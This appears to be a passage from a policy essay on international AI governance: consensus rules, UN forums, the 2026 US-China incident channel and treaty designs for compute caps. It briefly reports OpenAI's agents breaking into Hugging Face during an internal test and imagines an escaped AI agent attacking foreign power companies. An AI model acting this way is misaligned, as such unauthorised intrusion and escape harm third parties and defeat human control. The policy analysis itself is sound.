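A group gains little from being small if it includes the most reluctant state. In the earlier example of seven states, one would accept a limit on AI training of only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other six would accept at least 0.5. Even a pair of states could agree on a limit of at most 0.1 if one of them were the reluctant state. The other six could adopt 0.5 on their own, but their limit would not apply to the reluctant state's companies.

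Whether the six should go ahead depends on how much AI development the reluctant state hosts. A rough measure of an agreement is the strictness of its limit multiplied by the share of development it covers. The weak agreement among all seven has a strictness of 0.1 and covers all development, so it scores 0.1. The agreement among the six has a strictness of 0.5. If the reluctant state hosts 60 per cent of development, the six score 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, which is better. If it hosts 90 per cent, they score only 0.05. The two options are equal at 80 per cent. Companies may also move to the reluctant state to escape the limit. If that state starts with 60 per cent and half of the remaining development moves there, the six score 0.1, the same as the weak agreement.

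This measure suits ordinary harms, which grow with the amount of unregulated activity. If the main danger is one uncontrollable system, the measure overstates the value of the partial agreement, because a single developer outside the agreement could build that system.

### What the other states bring

In 2024 the UN estimated that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important international initiatives on AI, while a hundred states had joined none. Chesterman cites these figures as evidence that the initiatives have hardly been global. People in those hundred countries can lose jobs to AI or suffer AI-assisted cyberattacks, but their governments had no part in writing the rules.

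This is unfair, and it may also lead governments that had no say in a rule to suspect that its purpose is to hold them back. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that Pakistan's foreign minister warned at a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026 that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. China presents it as a way for developing countries to share in AI instead of depending on a few American companies. An agreement that offered such countries nothing would give them good reason to prefer China's organisation, or to welcome companies looking for looser rules.

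Open models make outsiders more important. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so people anywhere can run and alter it. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when his company tried to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, the safeguards on closed American models blocked its work, so his team used an open Chinese model instead. But attackers can download the same model and strip out its safeguards.

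As long as the best open models come from a few countries, their governments could limit what companies there publish in future, but they could do little about the copies people already have. If training also gets cheaper, more countries will be able to build dangerous systems, so an agreement between two states could work well at first but cover less of the problem each year. The two states would have to bring in other countries before those countries had much to give up by joining.

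Even a forum of nearly every state would leave out Taiwan, where companies make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Taiwan is not a member of the UN, and China would object to giving it a seat. Yet inspectors would need its government's help to track chips from the factory.

The case for including every state also doesn't require giving each one a veto. States that bear the risks could elect representatives, see the results of safety tests, and receive a share of the benefits, while a smaller group negotiated limits on the largest training runs. They would probably consider this less legitimate than an equal vote, but most of them now have neither a vote nor access to the test results.

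### Companies and the missing "we"

Chesterman found more than 400 uses of the word "we" in Maas's book on AI governance. He objects that an argument for why "we" need global rules does not explain why those who hold power would create them. In his account, a few companies make many of the important decisions about advanced AI: what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it.

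Events in September 2026 support his view. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in developing AI, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had also slowed its work. No treaty required these slowdowns, and the companies could reverse them at any time. Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

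Amodei and Altman asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better reporting of incidents. Their companies may sincerely want these measures and also stand to gain from them. Roytburg points out that both companies sell closed models, and that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the requirements Amodei and Altman proposed. Delangue, whose platform hosts open models, told the Council that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than the power of AI itself. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in principle while opposing any specific proposal.

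Companies also control much of the evidence. In *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus*, Knight complains that governments make expensive decisions using information from the companies they are trying to govern. A state that can't test a system itself will struggle to judge what a treaty should forbid.

Even so, Chesterman stresses that governments still have great power over markets, chips, infrastructure and the firms themselves. The American government could order a company to stop a training run, which Anthropic could not do to a competitor. Much of the companies' freedom therefore exists because their home governments have chosen to allow it. An agreement between two states would be enough in principle if both were willing to enforce it at home, but a declaration by eighty governments would achieve little if the leading developers and their home governments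 ignored it.

### What the broad forums have produced

The UN's main text on AI is the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future. At the last moment, Russia tried to add a clause against interference in countries' domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the clause, and then adopted the pact. Russia could not block the pact alone because the Assembly could decide the matter by vote.

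The Compact was weak even though the majority could outvote objectors. Chesterman, who was the principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, writes that there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious new structure. His account is evidence against blaming the consensus rule alone. The majority may have held back because rules that the leading AI states rejected would have had little effect, or because many governments did not want to pay for them.

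In the Compact, governments agreed to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly took until August 2025 to settle the terms, and it appointed the panel's forty members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States against. The panel reviews evidence on civilian AI and cannot give governments orders. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the panel warned in September that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face break-in. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI.

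The panel is evidence for the view that shared science is the easiest kind of agreement. Other states could create it, and it could do its work, despite opposition from the most powerful AI state. The Dialogue, whose first meeting the UN scheduled for July 2026 in Geneva, lets governments compare views but cannot make rules. Knight argued beforehand that people should judge it by whether it produced lasting ways to share knowledge and test AI systems, rather than by the strength of its final declaration.

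Governments have also met at a series of AI summits outside the UN. The table lists these summits alongside the main UN text and two later declarations.

| Meeting or text | Main result | Did the United States or China stay out? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | a declaration by 28 countries and the EU on the risks of advanced AI | no |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | safety pledges by 16 companies, and a statement by ministers | China did not sign the ministers' statement |
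| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | plans for a scientific panel and a dialogue | no |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | a statement by about 60 signatories on inclusive and sustainable AI | the United States did |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | a voluntary declaration on cooperation and wider access to AI | no |
| Call led by Finland and Norway, September 2026 | demands for testing, incident reporting and a possible new institution | both did |
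| Paris declaration, November 2026 | commitments by states and companies on testing and warnings | both did |

None of these documents is legally binding. The summits did lead to useful work, including the first AI safety institutes and an international scientific report on AI risks. But their focus drifted, and Chesterman reports that many people at the 2025 meeting thought it was more like a trade show for AI than a forum for managing it.

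How much a declaration requires of governments explains who signed better than the number of countries involved, but not completely. The United States and China both joined the declarations at Bletchley Park and New Delhi, although more than eighty countries and organisations endorsed the second. Neither joined the two smaller declarations of late 2026, which focused on controlling the most capable models. The 2025 Paris statement required very little, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it. A new American administration, hostile to international regulation of AI, had just taken office. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, while telling the same summit that it totally rejected global governance of AI.

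Europe has gone further in a smaller forum. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a binding convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. Parties can exclude national security activities, so the convention would not restrain the competition over advanced AI that worries people most.

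### The UN speeches and the Paris declaration of 2026

AI dominated the opening of the General Assembly in September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Aguirre reports that Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI in his last address to world leaders, and that President Macron of France and President Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. President Trump told the same meeting that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

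In the Security Council the next day, Amodei proposed that states begin with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They could then develop ways to verify one another's commitments, and finally a worldwide alert system. The first step would be fairly easy because most states already belong to a treaty that bans biological weapons, but verification would be much harder. The Council could make such rules binding on every UN member, but the United States and China could each veto them.

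Just before the speeches, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). "Frontier" models are the most capable ones. The leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and they wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21.

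Macron followed with a meeting in Paris on 9 November, which about fifty people attended, many by video. This time companies signed alongside governments. In the text published by the Dutch government as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclosing known risks and building mechanisms that can shut their models down, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to giving whistleblowers confidential ways to report dangers. All signatories agree to work on a common framework for evaluating models and to publish non-sensitive findings.

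The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies as supporters. The Dutch version, dated the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. It also adds verification to the list of areas that need immediate results. Being able to change the text this easily is convenient, but it also shows that the signatures carry little legal weight.

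According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the declaration, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not, although Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, took part in the meeting. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. The signatories set no common limit on acceptable risk, and they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" when they considered a permanent system for sharing warnings.

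Neither the United States nor China had to approve the September call or the Paris declaration, yet both texts are cautious. The drafters may have wanted to publish something quickly or to leave room for both countries to join later. Or, like the middle powers Chatham House describes, they may have feared losing access to American and Chinese technology. If so, excluding the two main objectors would strengthen what the others could agree on by less than one might hope.

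### What the United States and China have put in writing

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but announced no agreement. President Trump and President Xi agreed to start a regular dialogue when they met in May 2026. In September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, and China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security.

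Trump and Xi then met in Washington. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November, and an agreement to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House published the same two items.

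The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in the American version is about AI in general, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for all AI. Researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese list doesn't include this and uses "AI" throughout.

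Neither government has explained in public how the incident channel would work. Berkowitz says it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Some have compared the channel to the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline agreement, signed on 20 June 1963, included an annex describing the cables, radio link and teleprinters, and the line was working by 30 August, ten weeks later. About ten weeks after the Washington summit, there was still no public sign that the AI channel was in use.

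A hotline also needs somebody to answer it. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Rules about who must respond, and how soon, would matter more than the equipment.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in a speech that he expected the dialogue to cover best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported his remarks and noted that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails.

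The main result Bessent announced after Shenzhen was about weapons. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he says the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that involve AI. He also says AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second might require only that a person approve the start of a campaign. Bessent did not say which one the leaders had accepted.

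The Chinese account is more general. In *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language report by China's state news agency Xinhua, Xi says the two countries should improve coordination, prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. Xi had used almost the same words in Washington, when he was not speaking specifically about weapons. Nine days after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

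In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This earlier agreement covered much less than Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding, but it is better supported because both governments included it in their published accounts.

| Subject | Who has put it on record | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | both governments, in writing | officials held one exchange in September and planned another for November |
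| Incident channel | both governments, in writing | an agreement to establish it, with no public rules for its use |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent, as something he expected | no published arrangement |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview; Xi has called for human control of AI in general | no published text or explanation |
| "Super intelligence" as the shared term | the White House | Chinese officials still write "AI" |

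### Two vetoes instead of many

An agreement between two states avoids objections from a third, but each party still has a veto, so the agreement can go no further than the more reluctant one allows. So far the two have agreed to steps that require almost nothing of them, such as answering a telephone, attending meetings and repeating that humans should be in charge. Neither government has to delay an AI system to do any of these.

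The United States and China also seem fairly comfortable with the status quo. Before the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi sounded more cooperative in public but did not offer to limit Chinese development. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy specialist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so much as a way to compete that they will find it hard to take aggressive action together.

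In principle, talks between two states make it easier to trade one issue for another. Xi's main requests in September included looser American controls on AI chips, so Washington had something to offer in exchange for restraint. Instead, in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved despite the leaders' warmth. Bessent insisted that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition. Keeping the two separate may protect the understanding from the trade dispute, but it also means neither side used the dispute to get a stronger agreement.

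The two governments therefore reached agreement mostly by committing to less, not by escaping the problem of vetoes. But they agreed quickly. The plan for an incident channel went from an American proposal to a joint commitment within days, whereas the UN took almost a year to settle the terms of its panel and dialogue. A channel between two states needs no approval from the other 191, and these two are the most likely to mistake an AI accident for an attack by the other.

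The channel could be valuable for that reason alone. Suppose an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and began breaking into Chinese power companies. A prompt warning with technical details could keep the Chinese government from treating the break-ins as an act of war. The warning would not stop the laboratory from building a more capable agent the following month.

Progress on the channel between the United States and China is weak evidence that they will agree to limit AI development. Small agreements sometimes lead to larger ones, and officials who meet regularly may at least learn what the other side would accept. The hotline came less than two months before the test ban, but by then the superpowers had been negotiating about nuclear tests for years, and each could detect the other's atmospheric explosions from a distance. The United States and China have not begun to negotiate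 a limit on AI, and they could not check compliance without much closer access to each other's data centres.

### What coalitions of other states could do

Countries that want stricter rules can adopt them at home and coordinate with one another. Aguirre suggests that every country license AI companies, make them liable for harm, hold their executives criminally responsible in serious cases, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. He also wants a halt to the most dangerous research, but most countries have little of it on their own territory and could not order a halt elsewhere.

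Excluding companies from a market works better for a large coalition than for one small country. Suppose a safety requirement would cost a company 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. The company would rather leave a country that brings in 3 per cent than comply. If ten such countries imposed the requirement together, leaving them all would cost the company 30 per cent, so it would do better to comply. Under consensus, an extra member never raises the limit on what can be agreed, but in this kind of coalition it can make a stricter rule enforceable, provided the members agree on the rule.

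The example assumes that a company has to meet the requirement everywhere or lose the whole market. But it might release a safer version in those ten countries and keep selling the original elsewhere, or delay a launch until the governments relented. Rules on market access are also poorly suited to dangers that arise before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when there was no new product for a foreign regulator to keep off the market.

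The EU's AI Act is binding, and most major AI companies have agreed to follow the voluntary code that goes with it. But Chatham House finds that the "Brussels effect", in which other countries copy European rules, has not yet appeared in AI. France and Germany lobbied to weaken the act's requirements for general-purpose models, and slow growth and fear of American retaliation have since pushed the EU towards fewer rules. A coalition led by Europe would have to resist the same pressures.

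A few countries have more leverage because the AI industry cannot do without their products. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory those chips need. The Netherlands signed both the September call and the Paris declaration. If such countries made sales conditional on safety inspections, even the United States and China could not ignore them. But carrying out the threat would be expensive, and these countries depend on American technology and, in several cases, American military protection. Chatham House describes Pax Silica as a US-led coalition organised around secure supply chains and economic advantage. Its members have reason to cooperate with Washington over chips rather than use them as leverage against it.

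Coalitions can also deal with companies directly. Under the Paris declaration, Anthropic and OpenAI could report incidents and share test results with other governments even though the United States has not signed. If the arrangement worked, a Canadian or Japanese regulator could learn about a dangerous model without waiting for a treaty. However, the American government could still stop companies from sharing information that it considered sensitive, and Google and Meta have made no commitments.

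Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China and decides by consensus, so the standards could win the support of the most important states but lose most of their content in the process. A coalition would be in a better position if it had already made the standards binding on its own members, because those rules would stay in force even if the G20 rejected them. The countries that signed the September call have not yet done this, though neither the United States nor China could veto it.

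## Procedures that get round a single objector

Under consensus, one member can block a rule only because the members agreed to decide that way. The status quo bias therefore comes partly from the procedure they chose, and governments have found ways to reduce it. They have moved blocked texts to other forums, let majorities tighten existing rules, and made refusal less attractive. The lack of a central authority still limits these methods, because a state that dislikes the result can usually stay out or leave.

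### Moving the talks elsewhere

In June 1996, after more than two years of negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament, the Dutch chairman presented a draft treaty banning all nuclear test explosions. UNODA's *History of the Treaty* records that an overwhelming majority of members were ready to support it. India opposed it, complaining that the nuclear powers had not promised to disarm by any date and objecting to the conditions for the treaty's entry into force. Because the Conference works by consensus, India could stop it from adopting the text or sending it to the UN General Assembly.

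On 22 August Australia submitted an identical text to the Assembly. According to a United Nations record, one speaker in the debate defended this by pointing out that the Assembly had created the Conference, approved its budget and asked it to finish the treaty in time for signature that autumn. The Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Only Bhutan and Libya voted with India, according to a press release reproduced by ScienceBlog (1996).

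India could no longer block the text, but it could still keep the treaty from taking effect. Forty-four named states with nuclear reactors must all ratify it first, and India is one of them. Britain, China and Russia had wanted this condition so that they would not have to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force because it lacks ratification by nine of the forty-four: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, the United States and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. In September 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* put the total at 188 signatures and 179 ratifications.

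Testing has largely stopped anyway. Since the treaty opened for signature, the only countries known to have carried out nuclear explosions are India and Pakistan, which tested in 1998, and North Korea, which tested six times between 2006 and 2017. An organisation set up under the treaty runs a worldwide monitoring system, but it cannot demand on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect.

The treaty is only partly responsible for the halt in nuclear testing. The United States, Russia and Britain had stopped testing by 1992, and France and China finished their last tests in 1996 before they signed. The treaty probably did more to discourage these countries from starting again than to make them stop. The halt may not last. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia had both threatened in late 2025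 to resume testing. By September 2026 the United States had not done so.

Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines left the consensus forum earlier in the process. In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed only on modest restrictions. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. At the final negotiations in Oslo, two-thirds of the participants could adopt the text over objections. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and stayed out when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

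More than 160 states joined the landmine treaty, though Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out. Members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in them almost ended. But Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, the United States supplied some to Ukraine in 2024, and several of Russia's neighbours have since left the treaty.

The treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons has changed much less. A UN conference that could decide by vote adopted it in July 2017, with 122 states in favour, the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) counts 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons. The treaty may make nuclear weapons less respectable, but no nuclear power has dismantled any because of it.

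The difference lies mostly in who joined. Many members of the landmine treaty owned mines and could give them up without much military risk, whereas members of the nuclear treaty had no warheads to dismantle. A limit on large AI training runs adopted without the United States and China would resemble the nuclear treaty, because few of its members would have such runs to give up.

### Letting a majority change the rules

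A treaty adopted by majority can still be hard to keep up to date. Amendments normally bind only the states that accept them, and many governments are slow to accept them even when they have no objection. *Conventions*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization (the UN agency for shipping), reports that governments adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973. None of those amendments received enough acceptances to take effect.

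The organisation responded by counting silence as consent, a procedure known as tacit acceptance. IMO describes how it works for the convention on pollution from ships:

1. Two-thirds of the parties voting adopt an amendment.
2. They wait at least ten months. The amendment fails if objections come from a third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets make up half of world tonnage.
3. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that has not formally objected.

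Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. A state that objects alone exempts itself but does not block the amendment for the others, and its ships may still have to meet the new standard in other countries' ports.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) allows a two-thirds majority to change the limits on chemicals it already covers if the parties cannot reach consensus. That majority must include more than half of the developing countries voting and more than half of the others. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it.

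The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) shows how fast this can be. The parties agreed on a set of changes in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and most took effect for everyone on 5 August 1996. In 1987 governments had agreed only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Two such adjustments, in 1990 and 1992, changed the target to a complete phase-out by 1996 in industrial countries, with more time for developing ones.

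The parties have generally reached these decisions by consensus, but each knew that the others could call a vote. Adding a new chemical, however, requires an ordinary amendment, which binds only states that ratify it. If governments copied this arrangement for AI, a majority could lower an existing limit on training computation but could not extend the treaty to a different way of making systems more capable, such as giving a finished model more computing power while it works on a problem.

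### When members prefer not to vote

A dispute over shipping emissions shows what can happen when powerful states strongly oppose a plan that can pass by majority vote. In April 2025 members of the maritime organisation approved a plan to set a standard for ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded it. The vote was 63 to 16, according to India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed*. The plan still needed formal adoption by two-thirds of the voting parties that October, and the United States spent the summer campaigning against it.

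At the October meeting, opponents also challenged the amendment procedure. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), from the shipowners' association BIMCO, describes a proposal to require explicit acceptance for this plan instead of counting silence as consent. Under that rule, the plan might have taken effect much later or never. Before members could vote on the proposal, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The motion passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt net zero framework* reports that China and India voted for the delay after supporting the plan in April, while Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea abstained.

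In this case the plan lacked the votes. If the 49 governments that opposed the delay had voted for adoption and the 57 that supported it had voted against, the plan would have received 46 per cent, well short of the required two-thirds. The opponents did not need a veto, because American pressure had changed how governments voted.

Members met again in London and ended their talks on 4 December 2026 without adopting the plan. *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (Carbon Brief, 2026) reports that most members, including China, still backed it. The secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to hold a vote. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports his view that forcing a decision that divided members could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and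 certification.

Instead, members approved the outline of a weaker text. It leaves the new emissions targets open and would let companies invest in cleaner shipping, possibly at a profit, rather than pay into a common fund. The rules could not take effect before 2029, two years later than planned. As with the 2026 mandate on autonomous weapons, the majority accepted a weaker text to keep the objectors in the talks, although here the majority had the right to vote.

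Dominguez's reason has some force, because national governments have to enforce shipping rules, and a rule that large states ignore may achieve little. But his approach let objectors keep much of the influence that majority voting was meant to take from them. It also puts companies that invested early in cleaner ships at a disadvantage, since their competitors can go on using cheap fuel. An AI agreement would carry the same risk, because a clause allowing a two-thirds vote would be of little use if members were unwilling to outvote the United States or China.

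### Making refusal more expensive

Voting rules matter less if a reluctant state would lose more by staying out than by joining. The ozone agreement required its members to stop buying the controlled chemicals from countries outside it, and later to stop selling to them. Suppose staying outside such an agreement saves a country 5 units, but each member that stops trading with it costs it 0.5. With four members, staying out costs only 2, so it is worthwhile. With ten, the country is indifferent, and with thirty, staying out leaves it 10 worse off. The first members have to join for other reasons, but each one makes joining more attractive to the next.

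Members of an AI agreement could refuse to sell advanced chips or rent data centres to countries outside it. This might persuade a middle power with no chip industry of its own to join, but it would put much less pressure on China and hardly any on the United States. Members would also lose sales, so some might want to keep trading with outsiders.

A government may also refuse because it fears being the only one to keep the rules. A treaty can remove this fear by taking effect only when enough others have joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only after 55 states had ratified it, including industrial countries that had produced 55 per cent of that group's emissions in 1990. After the United States rejected the protocol, its supporters could not reach 55 per cent without Russia, because the two countries together had produced about 53 per cent of those emissions. Russia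 ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed to terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization.

A percentage threshold gives a veto only to the largest states, which can demand concessions in return for joining. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gave a veto to many more, because it requires ratification by forty-four listed states. Suppose an AI limit took effect once states with 90 per cent of the world's large-scale computing capacity had joined. Most countries could not hold it up, and each government could sign early knowing that its companies would face no limit until their main rivals did. The United States and China could each prevent the agreement from taking effect, but it would achieve little without both of them anyway.

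An expiry date can also persuade a reluctant government to accept an agreement, because a bad one would not bind it for ever. The effect of an expiry date depends on who decides on renewal. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and could be extended once, by up to five years, if both governments agreed. They extended it in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has now expired with no successor.

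The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of twenty-five years, but a majority of its parties could extend it. The parties made it permanent in 1995. A dissatisfied member could have withdrawn, but it could not have ended the treaty for everyone.

### A limit that has to keep falling

A limit on the computation used to train AI systems would be unusually sensitive to these rules, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every year, one unit of computation would do what took two units a year earlier. After three years, a fixed limit would allow eight times the original effective computation.

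Suppose the limit starts at 100, and most parties want to hold effective computation at that level. At the end of each year they vote to lower the limit enough to offset the gains so far. They vote for 50 after one year and 25 after two. The table shows the position at the end of the third year, before that year's vote can take effect.

| Amendment rule | Limit in force | Effective computation allowed | What one objector can do |
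|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 100 | 800 | keep the old limit for everyone |
| Tacit acceptance, in force after 16 months | 50, or 100 for an objector | 400, or 800 for an objector | exempt itself |
| Qualified majority, in force after 8 months | 25 | 200 | nothing, short of leaving |
| Automatic halving every year | 12.5 | 100 | nothing, unless it can win a vote to stop the cuts or decides to leave |

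Under tacit acceptance, the exemption could ruin the agreement, because the objector's companies could use twice as much computation as companies in the other states. Those states would probably object too rather than fall behind. If the drafters copied the rule on tonnage, a state with half the world's AI computing capacity could block the amendment by itself.

A qualified majority would do better, but the United States and China are unlikely to agree to let other countries outvote them. They might ask for separate majorities similar to those in the ozone agreement, one among leading AI states and one among all other countries. If the first group had only two members, a majority would require both, so each would again have a veto.

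Automatic halving avoids this difficulty because nobody has to vote for the next cut. A reluctant government would see the danger in advance, but governments have accepted a similar clause before. Under the original text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the 50 per cent cut in CFCs would apply unless the parties decided otherwise. Stopping it would have taken two-thirds of those voting, together representing two-thirds of consumption. If an AI agreement used the same kind of rule, with separate majorities for the leading states, the United States and China could each veto relaxing the limit instead of tightening it.

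A fixed schedule relies on a forecast of efficiency, which could be wrong. If efficiency tripled each year, effective computation would reach about 340 after three years despite the halving. If it grew by only 50 per cent a year, effective computation would fall to about 42, and the parties would be restricting developers far more than they had intended. They could ask an expert panel to measure efficiency and adjust the schedule, but every government would then have a reason to dispute the panel's figures. Inspection would also get harder each year, because by the end of the third year inspectors would have to find training runs one-eighth as large as at the start.

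### Deciding when a limit should end

Finke's paper, written for a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, deals with the opposite problem of when to loosen a limit. He assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap the computation used to train an AI system, and he accepts that a cap would not halt progress. None of the earlier treaties he examines sets conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mostly specify how a dissatisfied state can leave.

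Finke wants the conditions for raising the cap to reflect the real level of risk, to be easy to check, to leave states enough freedom, and to have worked in earlier treaties. No condition he considers does well on all four. A fixed date is easy to check, but developers who expected the cap to end could prepare for a rapid expansion. The parties could wait for a period without AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an accident. Progress in safety research would be the best guide to the risk, but researchers don't agree on how much progress would be enough. Finke also considers waiting for a joint international AI project. If the project needed a particular state as a member, that state could keep the cap in place by refusing to join.

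He therefore recommends leaving the question until later. The agreement would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for raising the cap. These would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw with four months' notice.

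The four-month figure is based on the fastest construction of a major AI data centre so far. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to catch up. The members would need to be free of the cap before that country finished building its data centre.

This plan lets governments start before they agree on what safe AI would require. But the cap appears to lapse if the parties cannot agree to extend it, so a government that no longer wanted the cap could end it by refusing an extension. Finke suggests that the consent of some of the signatories could be enough to move to the next phase, and the parties could apply the same idea to extensions. Even without a dispute, if efficiency doubled every year, a fixed cap would allow 32 times as much effective computation after five years and 128 times as much after seven.

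The parties could instead keep the cap until all of them agreed to end it. The veto that makes an agreement hard to reach would then protect it from repeal, as it protected the UN sanctions on Iraq. With a few exceptions, this is already the default in treaty law when a treaty has no clause on ending or leaving it. The rule would be valuable if governments became less worried about AI after a few quiet years, or if companies persuaded most of them that the cap was no longer necessary.

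But a veto over repeal does not stop a state from leaving if the treaty allows it. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences had no expiry date, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002. It has also withdrawn twice from the Paris Agreement on climate change. That agreement survived because the other parties still had reasons to cut emissions. If the United States or China left an agreement limiting AI, the other would probably follow within months.

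Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could catch up, partly because such clauses have caused disputes. Omitting it would make leaving harder to justify, but it might also discourage governments from joining, and a government that felt trapped could cheat in secret. With a clause, a government that wants to leave has to announce its decision and explain why, so everyone knows whom to blame. Its rivals then have four months to prepare, which some would use to get ready for their own large training runs.
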